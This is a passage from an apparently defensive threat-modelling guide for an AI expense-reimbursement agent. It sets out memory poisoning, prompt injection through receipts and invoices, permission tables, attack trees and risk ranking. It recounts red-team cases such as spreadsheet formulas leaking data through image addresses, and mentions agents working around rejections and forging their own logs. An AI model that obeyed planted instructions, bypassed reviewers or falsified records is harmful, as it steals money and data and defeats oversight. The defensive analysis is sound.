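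Dash and colleagues left shared memories out of their study, so their rates don't include the extra harm when one employee's note affects 1,999 others. But most of the attackers studied could write freely to the agent in conversation, which a supplier who sends an invoice can't do. As with injected instructions, a dishonest employee is better placed than a supplier to carry out the attack.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that commercial products are vulnerable too. Its attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT 5.4 and 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The planted memories worked best when they resembled useful background for the task, as a note about a restaurant's receipts would.

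### Rules that are out of date or do not apply

The policy store needs its own check, because it can cause a wrong decision even when every passage in it was once correct. Suppose the company lowers its meal limit from $60 to $50 on November 1, and someone adds the new policy to the store without removing the old one. The two passages differ only in the number and the date, so a search by meaning may return either.

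Deleting the old passage would create a different error, because an employee who claims in November for a dinner in October is entitled to the $60 limit. Each passage therefore needs a start date and an end date, and the program should use the date of the meal to rule out passages before it searches by meaning. The team should also check the agent's notes, since one saved in September may still give the limit as $60.

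*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines a similar fault in agent memory, where the system keeps returning a record after a user has withdrawn it. No attacker is involved. The paper suggests checking each record the search finds, before the agent sees it, to confirm that it is still valid.

The other risk, which the GitHub playbook lists but does not measure, is that an employee words a claim so that the agent retrieves a lenient passage. Suppose the company allows $50 for an ordinary meal and $120 a day for meals while travelling. An employee who has a $95 lunch near the office describes it as "meal during conference travel". The search finds the travel passage because the description resembles it, and the agent approves the lunch. The employee's wording determines which rule the agent reads, so this can happen even when the employee has planted nothing in the store and both passages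 are up to date.

A developer can measure this risk in an afternoon by submitting one receipt with ten different descriptions and comparing the passages the program retrieves. If the rule changes with the wording, the program could instead select it using facts the employee doesn't control, such as a travel booking or the department in the HR record. A company with a short expense policy could include the whole policy in every prompt. The right rule would then always be in the context, however the employee worded the description, though the model might still apply the wrong one.

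All this assumes that employees can't edit the store, which the team's list of assumptions still marks as unchecked. It is worth checking soon. Srivastava and He cite earlier work in which a handful of texts planted in a knowledge base produced the attacker's chosen answer nearly 90% of the time.

### Whether the agent needs free-text notes

Much of what the example agent remembers could be stored somewhere safer. The claims database already records what each employee has claimed, so the agent can search for duplicate receipts without keeping notes. A table of merchants could hold each restaurant's name, its category and whether it prints the tip separately. If only finance staff can change the table, a claim description can't become a rule. The Harbour Grill exception would need a field such as "itemised receipt required", and someone in finance would have to set it to "no".

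The company would lose some convenience. A developer has to think of a field in advance, whereas a note can record anything, such as the fact that a hotel splits one stay across two invoices. The agent would also stop learning from reviewers' corrections, so the three reviewers might answer the same question every month. An employee who replied to an email after a week might have to explain the claim again, unless the program saved the conversation with that claim. In tests by Dash and colleagues, the agent that wrote and read its memory more freely, to do better on long tasks, was also easier to poison. Memory defences such as MemLineage are meant to reduce that risk while keeping the benefits of memory.

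Removing the notes would not completely prevent the four-week fraud. If the duplicate search returns the full text of earlier claims, each marked "paid", the model can still treat card slips from Harbour Grill as acceptable on the basis of those claims. The search should return only whether a matching receipt exists and the number of the earlier claim.

Starting without free-text notes seems better for an agent that handles small, repetitive claims. The company can run it that way for a month and ask the reviewers to record every question they have to answer twice. If the list is short, or most of the answers would fit in the merchant table, the agent doesn't need the notes.

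## Checking tools, permissions and human approval

An instruction hidden in a receipt or a saved note can make the agent do only what its tools allow. The team has already listed the service account's permissions, but an entry such as "change a claim's status" doesn't show everything an attacker could do with it. The team has to work that out for each tool and then for the tools in combination. It also has to examine the three reviewers' approval, because that releases money too.

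### The permission table

A permission table has one row for each tool the model can request. The team fills in a row by answering four questions:

1. Whose authority does the tool use? Find the login that carries out the call, and check whether the employee making the claim could do the same thing without the agent.
2. What is the widest thing the tool can do? Ignore the agent's standing instructions and look at what the connected system would accept, including every record, every field, the largest amount and any number of calls.
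3. Can the company undo it? Name the person who would reverse the action and what they would need.
4. Can untrusted text be in view when the model calls the tool?

In the first draft of the example agent, two of the answers are the same for every tool. Every call uses the service account, and a receipt can be in the model's context during any call because the program offers every tool in every round. The table therefore leaves out those two answers. It shows what the employee could do without the agent, which varies by tool, and adds a column for what the job does not need.

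| Tool | What the employee could do alone | The widest thing the agent can do | Can the company undo it? | What the job does not need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read claims and attachments | Read their own claims | Read every claim from all 2,000 employees | Not if the text leaves the company | Other people's claims, beyond a check for duplicates |
| Search the policy store | Read the policy | Read every rule | There is nothing to undo | Nothing to remove |
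| Read HR records | Read their own record | Read everyone's salary and home address | Not if the data leaves the company | Anything except the claimant's name, grade and department |
| Read and write long-term memory | Nothing | Save a false rule that affects every later claim | Only by finding the note and any later notes based on it | Probably all free-text notes |
| Email any address | Write to anyone under their own name | Send anything in the context to a stranger in the company's name | No | Addresses outside the company |
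| Change a claim's status | Submit their own claim | Mark any claim as approved, even if no reviewer has seen it | Yes, until the payment goes out | The power to record a reviewer's approval |
| Edit bank details | Change their own | Redirect the reimbursements of all 2,000 employees | Yes for the record, perhaps not for money already sent | The whole tool |
| Issue payments | Nothing | Send $10,000 at a time, as often as the model requests it | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | Payments above the claimed amount, or above $250 without a reviewer's approval |
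| Write the agent's own log | Nothing | Add false entries and perhaps change old ones | Only from a separate copy | The whole tool |

Eight of the nine tools can do more than the job needs. The payment tool's limit is 40 times the largest payment the agent is supposed to make without a reviewer.

Developers are most likely to argue about the last column, because each permission seemed useful to somebody. A simple test is to ask for a real expense claim that the agent couldn't process without the permission. No claim requires the power to edit bank details, so that permission is only a convenience, and the company has to decide whether it is worth the risk.

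### The trip that cost nothing

A tool can do much more than its name suggests. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which the security company's researchers built a travel-booking agent with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making agents without writing code. They gave it invented customers and card numbers, along with restrictive instructions. Customers could use it to book a trip, look up a reservation or change details such as the dates and the number of guests.

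The researchers then typed requests as a customer would, so their attack was direct prompt injection. The agent first refused to list its tools, but listed them all when the researchers presented the request as part of its own instructions. The researchers had chosen a lookup tool that returns one reservation at a time, expecting this to keep customers' data apart. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the tool once for each number and returned the card details for all three.

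They also asked the agent to change the price of a trip. The agent had permission to update every field in a reservation, including the price, and it cut the price from $1,000 to $0.

Tenable sells AI security products, and its researchers chose the permissions, so the test doesn't show how common these mistakes are. But both would be easy to make in an expense agent. For example, even if an HR tool returns only one record per call, the model can retrieve all 2,000 records by calling it repeatedly.

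The example agent has a weakness similar to the editable price. The program records a reviewer's approval as the claim's status, which the agent can change to anything. An injected instruction could get the agent to mark a $4,000 claim as approved and then pay it. Tenable recommends limiting write access to particular fields or values, even if that means splitting the company's data stores.

### Service accounts and delegated authority

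An agent that uses a service account logs in to each connected system with the same account, whoever's claim it is handling. The HR system therefore can't distinguish a lookup for a lunch claim from one prompted by instructions in a supplier's invoice. OWASP notes that service accounts may also lack the session-based oversight applied to people's logins, which makes misuse harder to notice.

The alternative is delegated authority. When an employee submits a claim, the program obtains a short-lived credential to act for that employee and sends it with each request. The connected system then applies the employee's own rights. If a receipt contains an instruction to fetch the finance director's salary and the agent follows it, the HR system rejects the request because the employee isn't allowed to see that salary. This works even if nobody detects the injection. It resembles Hardy's remedy for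 the compiler, in which the request carried the user's own right to write a file.

Delegation limits the damage but doesn't prevent every attack. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes agents that operate a web browser through the user's own logins as textbook confused deputies, because a hostile page can turn the user's authority against the user. The café's footnote from the earlier example would still work under delegated authority, because employees are allowed to change their own bank details and the payee system would accept the change.

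Some tools can't use the employee's authority. Employees have no right to pay themselves, so the payment has to come from an account with more authority than the claimant. The duplicate check needs access to other people's claims, since two colleagues may both claim for the same dinner. When a hotel emails an invoice to the claims inbox, no employee is logged in, so the program has to determine whose authority applies. If it relies on the name in the message, the sender can choose whose authority it uses.

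Delegation can also give the agent too much access. OWASP warns that agents may inherit excessive permissions from a user's session. If the finance director claims for a lunch, the agent should not gain the director's access to the company's accounts. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, recommends limiting privileges by task as well as by tool. For a lunch claim, the agent would then have access only to the claim and the claimant's own HR record, whoever the claimant is.

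### Harmless tools in combination

The example agent can read HR records and send email, so it could email an employee's home address to a stranger. This leak requires both tools, so a reviewer who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong.

Nine tools make 36 pairs, which a team can go through in an afternoon. For each pair, the question is whether one tool could supply what the other needs to do harm. These pairs stand out in the example agent:

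- **Edit bank details and issue payments.** The money goes to a thief even if the payment tool accepts only registered payees.
- **Change a claim's status and issue payments.** The agent approves a claim and then pays it.
- **Read claims and write memory.** One employee's excuse becomes a rule for everybody.
- **Issue payments and write the log.** A false payment comes with a false explanation.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quick test for the risk of data theft that, unlike checking pairs alone, covers where the hostile instruction comes from. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending the private data out. He doubts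 that products for detecting injections can make the combination safe, because a determined attacker can still get past one that catches 95% of attacks.

The example agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta whenever it handles a claim: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to send data out. It needs to read receipts and use some personal data to do its job, so the team should focus on the ways it can send data out, starting by finding them all. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison says these are generally the easiest of the three to remove.

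### How a spreadsheet formula sent data out

Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and expense software, also offers an agent called Sheets AI that edits spreadsheets. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes how the security firm got confidential figures out of it. The demonstration went as follows:

1. A user opened a workbook containing a confidential financial model.
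2. The user imported a set of industry growth statistics from an outside source into a separate tab. White text on a white background in that tab contained instructions for the agent.
3. The user asked the agent to compare the company's figures with the industry's.
4. The agent followed the hidden instructions. It collected the confidential figures and wrote a formula that displays an image from a web address. The address belonged to the attacker, and the agent had added the figures to the end of it.
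5. The agent inserted the formula without asking for approval. The spreadsheet tried to load the image, and the figures appeared in the log of the attacker's server.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on February 19, 2026, and sent reminders on February 27 and March 13. Ramp confirmed receipt on March 14, explaining that the report had arrived while it was changing its disclosure programme. It announced a fix on March 16. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells monitoring of AI products, but Ramp's confirmation of the fix supports PromptArmor's account.

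The agent had no email tool and could only edit cells, which sounds like an internal action, but the spreadsheet software sent the data when it loaded the image. EchoLeak also relied on an image address, but there the employee's browser made the request.

Limiting recipients doesn't necessarily stop data leaking by email. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside sites, so data leaked when the user opened one. Even if the expense agent could email only employees, an attacker might still extract data through an image in the closing message.

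When the team works out everything a tool can do, it has to include what other software does with the tool's output. In the example company, the agent's text goes to reviewers' screens, employees' inboxes and perhaps a spreadsheet that finance exports each month. If any of these loads images or runs formulas, an agent with permission to write a claim summary can also send data out of the company.

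### The Rule of Two

The trifecta test covers only data theft. If the developers removed the agent's access to HR records and its email tool, a line on a receipt could still make the agent approve a dinner that breaks the rules. The company would then lose money without any private data leaking.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to cover actions as well as leaks. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

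- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a database entry or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The example agent reads receipts (A), has access to HR records and the payment system (B), and sends payments and emails (C), so it breaks the rule for each of the 2,400 claims a month that it pays without review.

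Meta counts the properties within a session, which starts with a fresh context. The example agent's long-term memory carries text from one session to the next, so reading the receipt in one session and paying in another may not be enough to comply. A session that reads notes based on old receipts still has property A, even if it never opens a receipt.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because including "changing state" covers harms that his trifecta leaves out. He then added a correction, objecting that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data.

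An expense agent could fall into this gap. Suppose it reads receipts and marks claims as approved, and the company's payroll software pays the approved claims overnight. The agent has no HR access, email or payment tool. If the team decides that the claims database is not a "sensitive system", the agent has only properties A and C and satisfies the rule. It also passes the trifecta test, because it can't send anything out. But a false approval in the database would still lead to a false payment. The team can avoid this by treating any record that triggers a payment as a sensitive system.

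Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't address excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Forged receipts are outside the rule's scope too. Meta says the rule is hard to apply to background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. An agent that pays thousands of small claims is similar to such a process.

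### What the reviewer approves

A reviewer's approval lets the agent pay a claim that it should not pay on its own, so approval belongs in the permission table as a tenth row. An approval uses the reviewer's authority and can release at most $10,000. Untrusted text can be present here too, because the model has the receipt in its context when it writes the reviewer's summary.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks through the summaries an agent gives to human reviewers. A harmless-looking summary would exploit automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a machine tells them. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain text instructing the agent to describe a claim as routine and leave out a recent change of bank account. A reviewer who read only the summary could then approve the claim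 without knowing that the account had changed.

Approval prompts can also leave out what users need to know before they agree. PromptArmor found a flaw like Ramp's in Claude for Excel, which did ask users to approve edits, but the prompt didn't show the formula. Anthropic changed the product to display a red warning with the full formula. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For instance, a command to run a script doesn't show what the script will do.

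The expense equivalent would be a screen that says "Client dinner, $240, within policy" above an approve button. A better screen would show the receipt, the policy rule, the amount, the account that will receive the money and the date that account was last changed. Ordinary software can fetch all of this without the model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar choice for an automated approver. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks each risky action by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the second model to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain injected instructions.

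OWASP recommends AI-written explanations to help reviewers decide faster. These can be useful when a reviewer has to check a 12-page hotel bill. But the reviewer should be able to see which text the model wrote, and the facts that determine the payment should come from the company's records.

The details of a payment also need to stay fixed after a reviewer approves it. In the first draft, the reviewer approves a claim and the agent pays it later. If the bank details change in between, the money goes to an account the reviewer didn't approve.

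### Claims just below the limit

The $250 limit determines which claims a person reviews, and employees will learn what it is. Someone who claims $249 for an invented expense once a week would collect $12,948 a year without human review. An honest employee may also keep a dinner under $250 to avoid waiting for approval, so a $245 claim is not in itself evidence of fraud.

A finance team can check for this by counting a few months' claims in $10 bands. The number of claims should change gradually from one band to the next. If there are 40 claims between $230 and $240, 90 between $240 and $250 and 30 between $250 and $260, many people are probably aiming for the limit. The team can then see whether a few employees or merchants account for most of the excess.

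Lowering the limit gives the reviewers more work, and an attacker can still keep claims under the new limit. At 3 minutes a claim, the present 600 referrals take 30 hours a month, or 10 hours for each of the three reviewers. If the company lowered the limit until 1,800 claims needed review, they would take 90 hours, or 30 hours each. If the reviewers could still spare only 10 hours each, they would have one minute per claim, barely enough to open the receipt and find the rule.

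### How carefully people check

The best figures on how people respond to agents' requests come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives approval rates for real users and reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

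In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. Another first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, and mostly chose "ask".

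| Who decided | What they decided on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Permission prompts, mostly routine | Approved 97% |
| Claude Code users | Plans for a piece of work | Rejected 39% |
| Anthropic's paid testers | One dangerous command each | Stopped 13.6% |
| Yan's participants, asked about everything | Actions beyond the request | Approved 40.3% |
| Yan's participants, asked under their own rules | Actions beyond the request | Approved 66.8% |

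Most of the requests were probably safe, so the 97% figure doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment is stronger evidence, since every tester should have refused the command. Testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had a reason to want this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Willison accepts that constant confirmation requests wear people out and that auto mode is better, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

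Yan's study is closer to expenses because some of the unrequested actions were small purchases. Among people who decided on every action, 32.4% approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for, compared with 61.3% of those whose rules sent the purchase back to them. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since people with an "allow" or "never" rule for spending didn't see the request. No real money was involved, and participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass.

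The group with rules let more unrequested actions through, but Yan found no reliable difference in how much control the groups felt they had. A company therefore can't judge its reviewers by asking whether they feel in control. It also shouldn't treat a reviewer's steady approvals as a sign that the agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

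None of these people were finance reviewers, who might do much better because their job is to look for improper claims and they may have to answer for what they approve. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people look harder at a few substantial decisions than at many small ones. The company can measure its own reviewers by adding 20 invented bad claims to a month's queue and counting how many they stop. At 3 minutes each, checking them would take an hour of the reviewers' time.

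Referring more claims to a human reviewer could make the company less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. The actions came from coding agents, and software decided which ones to refer. When the reviewer's reliability started to fall after 25 reviews, 42% of dangerous actions got through if the software referred 64% of all actions, and 57% if it referred every action. This pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has yet fitted the model to data from real people.

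The same simulation included a flooding attack like the one in OWASP's expense example. The attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software referred 88% of routine actions to a human, but never when it referred 26%. At the example company, an outsider could try this by sending hundreds of confusing invoices to the claims inbox.

An agent may also work around a rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* quotes a user who refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued another way. After a rejection, the expense agent might rewrite its summary and send the claim back to the queue, where a different reviewer picks it up. OWASP recommends flagging high-risk decisions that people first deny and later approve.

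### Why the agent must not edit its own log

An attacker who controls the example agent also controls its log. The agent could pay a false claim and record that a reviewer had approved it, so an investigator might conclude that the payment was legitimate.

An agent that can add log entries but not change old ones can still add false entries or leave out an action. Even without an attacker, the model's explanation of a payment is generated text and may not match what the program did. Ordinary software should therefore record each tool call, using a login that the agent cannot use. Each entry should contain the exact amount, account and claim number. The log can also include the model's explanation if it is labelled as the model's.

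OWASP recommends that logs be cryptographically signed and unchangeable. To sign an entry, software uses a secret key to compute a code from the text. If someone later alters the text, the code no longer matches. The key has to be stored where the agent can't access it, because otherwise the agent could sign false entries.

By default, the auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code is meant to block attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions. The expense agent needs the same two restrictions, since the permission table would be unreliable if the agent could widen its own access.

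The bank statement gives the company a second record of payments, which the agent can't alter. An accountant can match each payment to a claim and a log entry, and investigate any payment that has no entry. The statement is less useful when someone has redirected an employee's money. It shows that a payment went to a new account, but not whether the employee asked for the change or text in a receipt prompted it. To find that out, an investigator needs a log of the text in the model's context when it requested the change.

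## Tracing and ranking attack paths

The team has a long list of findings, including an inbox open to anyone, an HR tool that returns whole records and a memory that stores excuses as rules. Next, the team joins these findings into attack paths and decides which paths matter most.

Working backwards from the most serious losses produces four paths for the example agent:

- **Path A:** Text in a merchant's receipt leads the agent to pay far more than the meal cost.
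- **Path B:** Notes from a series of small exceptions let false claims through, as with the Harbour Grill card slips.
- **Path C:** An outsider emails an invoice, and the agent sends out employee records.
- **Path D:** An attacker floods the reviewers with referrals, and one of them approves a large false claim.

### Attack trees

An attack tree shows every route the team can think of to one goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a safe. Opening the safe is the goal at the top, and below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly. Any one of these is enough, but some steps further down the tree must succeed together. To overhear the combination, for example, an attacker has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers.

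The team can then mark each step at the bottom as possible or impossible and work upwards. A goal with alternatives is possible if any of them is, and a goal that needs several steps is possible only if they all are. Similarly, the attacker's cost for a goal with alternatives is that of the cheapest one, and the cost for a goal that needs several steps is their sum.

Schneier uses costs to test a countermeasure. In his example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the safe's combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack still costs only $60,000, because the attacker switches to threats.

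The goal needs precise wording. Schneider warns that a goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" leads to a tree that is still vague three levels down. He suggests a sentence that names the attacker, the aim and the harm. For path C, the sentence might be "As an outsider, I want the agent to send me employee records, so that I can pose as members of staff."

An indented outline is easy to write but can be ambiguous. *Attack Trees* (Shostack, 2014) includes an outline of an attack on voting equipment that doesn't show whether the attacker needs every step or just one. The trees below avoid this by putting "ALL of" or "ANY of" directly above the steps it applies to.

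```
GOAL A: An attacker pockets an inflated payment
ALL of:
  A1  Hostile text is on a receipt
      ANY of:
        A1.1  The merchant prints it there
        A1.2  An employee edits it into the photo or PDF
  A2  The text reaches the context
      ANY of:
        A2.1  Text extraction picks it up
        A2.2  The model reads it in the photo
  A3  The model follows it and requests an inflated payment
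  A4  The payment goes through
      ALL of:
        A4.1  The program doesn't check the amount or approval
        A4.2  The amount is within the bank's $10,000 limit
  A5  The money reaches the attacker
      ANY of:
        A5.1  The model also changes the payee's bank details
        A5.2  The claimant is the attacker or shares the money
```

Step A5 is easy to forget. The agent reimburses employees, so if a café only inflated the payment, the extra money would go to its customer. To profit, the café would also need the model to change the bank details, or an accomplice. A dishonest employee needs neither, so the employee is a more likely attacker on this path than the merchant.

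```
GOAL C: An outsider obtains employee records
ALL of:
  C1  The outsider's text reaches the context
      ANY of:
        C1.1  The outsider emails an invoice to the claims inbox
        C1.2  An employee forwards the outsider's invoice
  C2  Employee records are in the context
      ANY of:
        C2.1  The agent has fetched the claimant's record
        C2.2  The model follows the text and requests more records
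  C3  The model follows the text and puts the records in its output
  C4  The output leaves the company
      ANY of:
        C4.1  The email tool sends it to the outsider
        C4.2  A mail program or reviewer's screen loads an image
              whose web address contains the records
        C4.3  A spreadsheet runs a formula that does the same
```

In the first draft of the example agent, nothing rules out any step in tree A. In tree C, the team still has to confirm only steps C4.2 and C4.3. Both depend on which programs display the agent's text.

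Paths B and D are simpler to draw because they have few alternatives. In path B, the agent has to pay a weak claim, save a note about it, find that note again and apply it to a false claim below $250. In path D, the attacker has to get many claims referred, submit a large false claim among them, and have a hurried reviewer approve it. Anyone can send the flood of claims, but only someone with an employee's login can submit the false claim and collect the money.

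### Where one control cuts several branches

A defender can stop the attack in a tree by making any one of its "ALL of" steps impossible, but that means blocking every alternative beneath the step. If the company stopped the agent from emailing outside addresses, it would block C4.1, but the attacker could switch to C4.2 or C4.3, as the briber did with the safe. If the HR tool returned only the claimant's name, grade and department, both alternatives under C2 would yield little worth stealing.

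Some controls affect more than one tree. Withholding the payment, bank details and email tools while untrusted text is in view would block A3, A5.1 and C4.1. In his conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider recommends looking for the control that weakens the most paths for the least effort. His example is a list of approved network addresses, which would help against three data leaks.

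If one control blocks many attack paths, its failure can open all of them at once. Schneider therefore wants at least two independent controls on every high-priority step.

The team's trees may not include every route, since, as Shostack points out, nobody can know how many branches a tree should have. One check is to compare them with a tree based on real cases, such as the one he reproduces from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Its branch on expense claims has four entries: mischaracterised expenses, overstated expenses, fictitious expenses and multiple reimbursements. The birthday dinner in path B is a mischaracterised expense, path A produces an overstated one, and the large claim in path D could be fictitious. None of the four paths covers multiple reimbursements. The team is assuming that the agent's duplicate search will prevent them, and should add this to its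 list of unchecked assumptions.

Shostack also advises marking impossible steps instead of deleting them, so colleagues can see that someone considered them. He is wary of building trees by committee. A team studying election security tried to sort its threats into a tree in a group session, but this didn't work until individuals took over.

### What repeated tries do to the odds

An attacker on path A or C can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

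```
1 - (1 - p)^k
```

The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one works. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the IPI benchmark had a 0.2% success rate for one attempt, so the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%, for 15 attempts. The published figure is 2.0%. Rounding in the 0.2% figure can't explain the gap, since even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

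The same thing happens with other models. The table includes older results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | Success on one try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
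| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula gives too high a figure because the tries are not independent. An average success rate mixes situations where the attack often works with others where it almost never does, and repeating the attack in the latter adds little. Suppose the attack works 6% of the time in one situation out of 30 and never in the other 29, for an average of 0.2%. In the one weak situation, 15 tries succeed at least once 60% of the time, which averages to 2.0% across all 30. These proportions are invented and match the published figure, but other mixtures would too.

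For the expense agent, this means a supplier whose invoice has failed 14 times will probably fail again with the same invoice, but an invoice that works once is likely to work next month as well. The formula can also give too low an estimate, because an attacker who reads the agent's replies and improves the text after each failure has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. A failed attempt may also alert someone, which ends the series early.

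The average number of successes is easier to estimate, because the attempts don't have to be independent. If 20 hostile invoices arrive each year and 1% of such invoices work, the company should expect an average of 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years, even if the successes come in clusters.

### Ranking the four paths

Expected loss is the number of attempts in a year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the loss when it does. Each cell in the table gives a best estimate followed by a range. "Borrowed" means the figure comes from tests on other agents.

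| Path | Attempts a year | Chance that one works | Loss if it works | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: receipt | 5 (1 to 20), guess | 1% (0.2% to 3.7%), borrowed | $10,000 ($1,000 to $50,000), partly a guess | $500 ($2 to $37,000) |
| B: memory | 5 (2 to 20), guess | 10% (4% to 26%), borrowed | $2,880 ($240 to $12,480), partly a guess | $1,440 ($19 to $65,000) |
| C: invoice | 20 (5 to 100), guess | 1% (0.2% to 3.7%), borrowed | $50,000 ($10,000 to $200,000), guess | $10,000 ($100 to $740,000) |
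| D: flood | 0.5 (0.1 to 2), guess | 40% (10% to 80%), guess | $4,000 ($1,000 to $10,000), partly a guess | $800 ($10 to $16,000) |

The guessed number of attempts is four times as high for path C as for path A because someone who emails an invoice can use a false name. On path A, a merchant who prints hostile text on a receipt also prints the business's name there, which should discourage most merchants.

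For A and C, the chance of success ranges from Opus 5's rate on the IPI benchmark to its rate in the browser test without safeguards. Neither test closely resembles the expense agent, and 1% is a figure between the two rates. For B, the range comes from the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested with invented accounts of past tasks. The 40% for D counts as a guess because it comes from Turan's simulation of a flooded reviewer, which involved no real reviewers.

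The bank's limit caps the loss from a single payment on path A at $10,000, but the number of payments before anyone notices is a guess. The upper figure assumes five.

Path B's loss assumes one $240 dinner a month for a year, because ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) found that a typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. ACFE's median loss of $104,000 is a poor guide here, since it equals about 433 such dinners. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* reports a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months, which is also far above anything likely on this path. The ACFE cases include many kinds of fraud by people with access to much larger sums.

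Less research also supports the estimates for paths B and D. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked agents and published their materials, along with 11 benchmarks. Most of the evidence concerned attacks through prompts, memory and tools. Less of it covered threats that persist or develop over a long period, like path B, which takes weeks, or threats that involve people working with agents, like path D.

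The ranges are very wide because each lower figure is calculated with every input at its lowest value, and each upper figure with every input at its highest. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a more useful check is to change one input by a factor of ten and see whether the ranking changes.

| Change | A | B | C | D | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $1,440 | $10,000 | $800 | C, B, D, A |
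| 50 hostile receipts instead of 5 | $5,000 | $1,440 | $10,000 | $800 | C, A, B, D |
| 50 dishonest employees instead of 5 | $500 | $14,400 | $10,000 | $800 | B, C, D, A |
| A leak costs $5,000 instead of $50,000 | $500 | $1,440 | $1,000 | $800 | B, C, D, A |
| Injections work 0.1% of the time instead of 1% | $50 | $1,440 | $1,000 | $800 | B, C, D, A |

Path C is first or second in every row, so the team can start there without first agreeing on the estimates. Path A moves from last to second if there are more hostile receipts than the team expects. Fifty dishonest employees is also a plausible estimate, because it is only 2.5% of the workforce, a much smaller share than admitted to faking receipts in the Emburse survey.

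The team can replace some of these guesses with data fairly easily. For example, it could search the last three months of mail in the claims inbox for hidden text and count the results. That would give a better figure for path C than more discussion would, although the search would miss instructions in plain view.

### Other ways to score a threat

Many companies use a simpler grid, rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means 0.01 to 0.1 successes a year and 3 means 0.1 to 1, while an impact of 2 means a loss of $1,000 to $9,999 and 3 means $10,000 to $99,999. Path C then scores 3 × 3 = 9, and the other three all score 6. The tie is fair because the guesses are rough, but scores can mislead near the edge of a band. If path A's loss were $9,999 instead of $10,000, its score would fall from 6 to 4.

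DREAD, an older scheme from Microsoft, rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, often from 1 to 10, and averages the five. Reproducibility is hard to rate for an agent. One analyst might give path A a 2, because a single hostile receipt rarely works, and another might give it a 9, because a café can print the same text on every receipt. That disagreement moves the average by 1.4 points, and a reader who sees only the average won't know about it.

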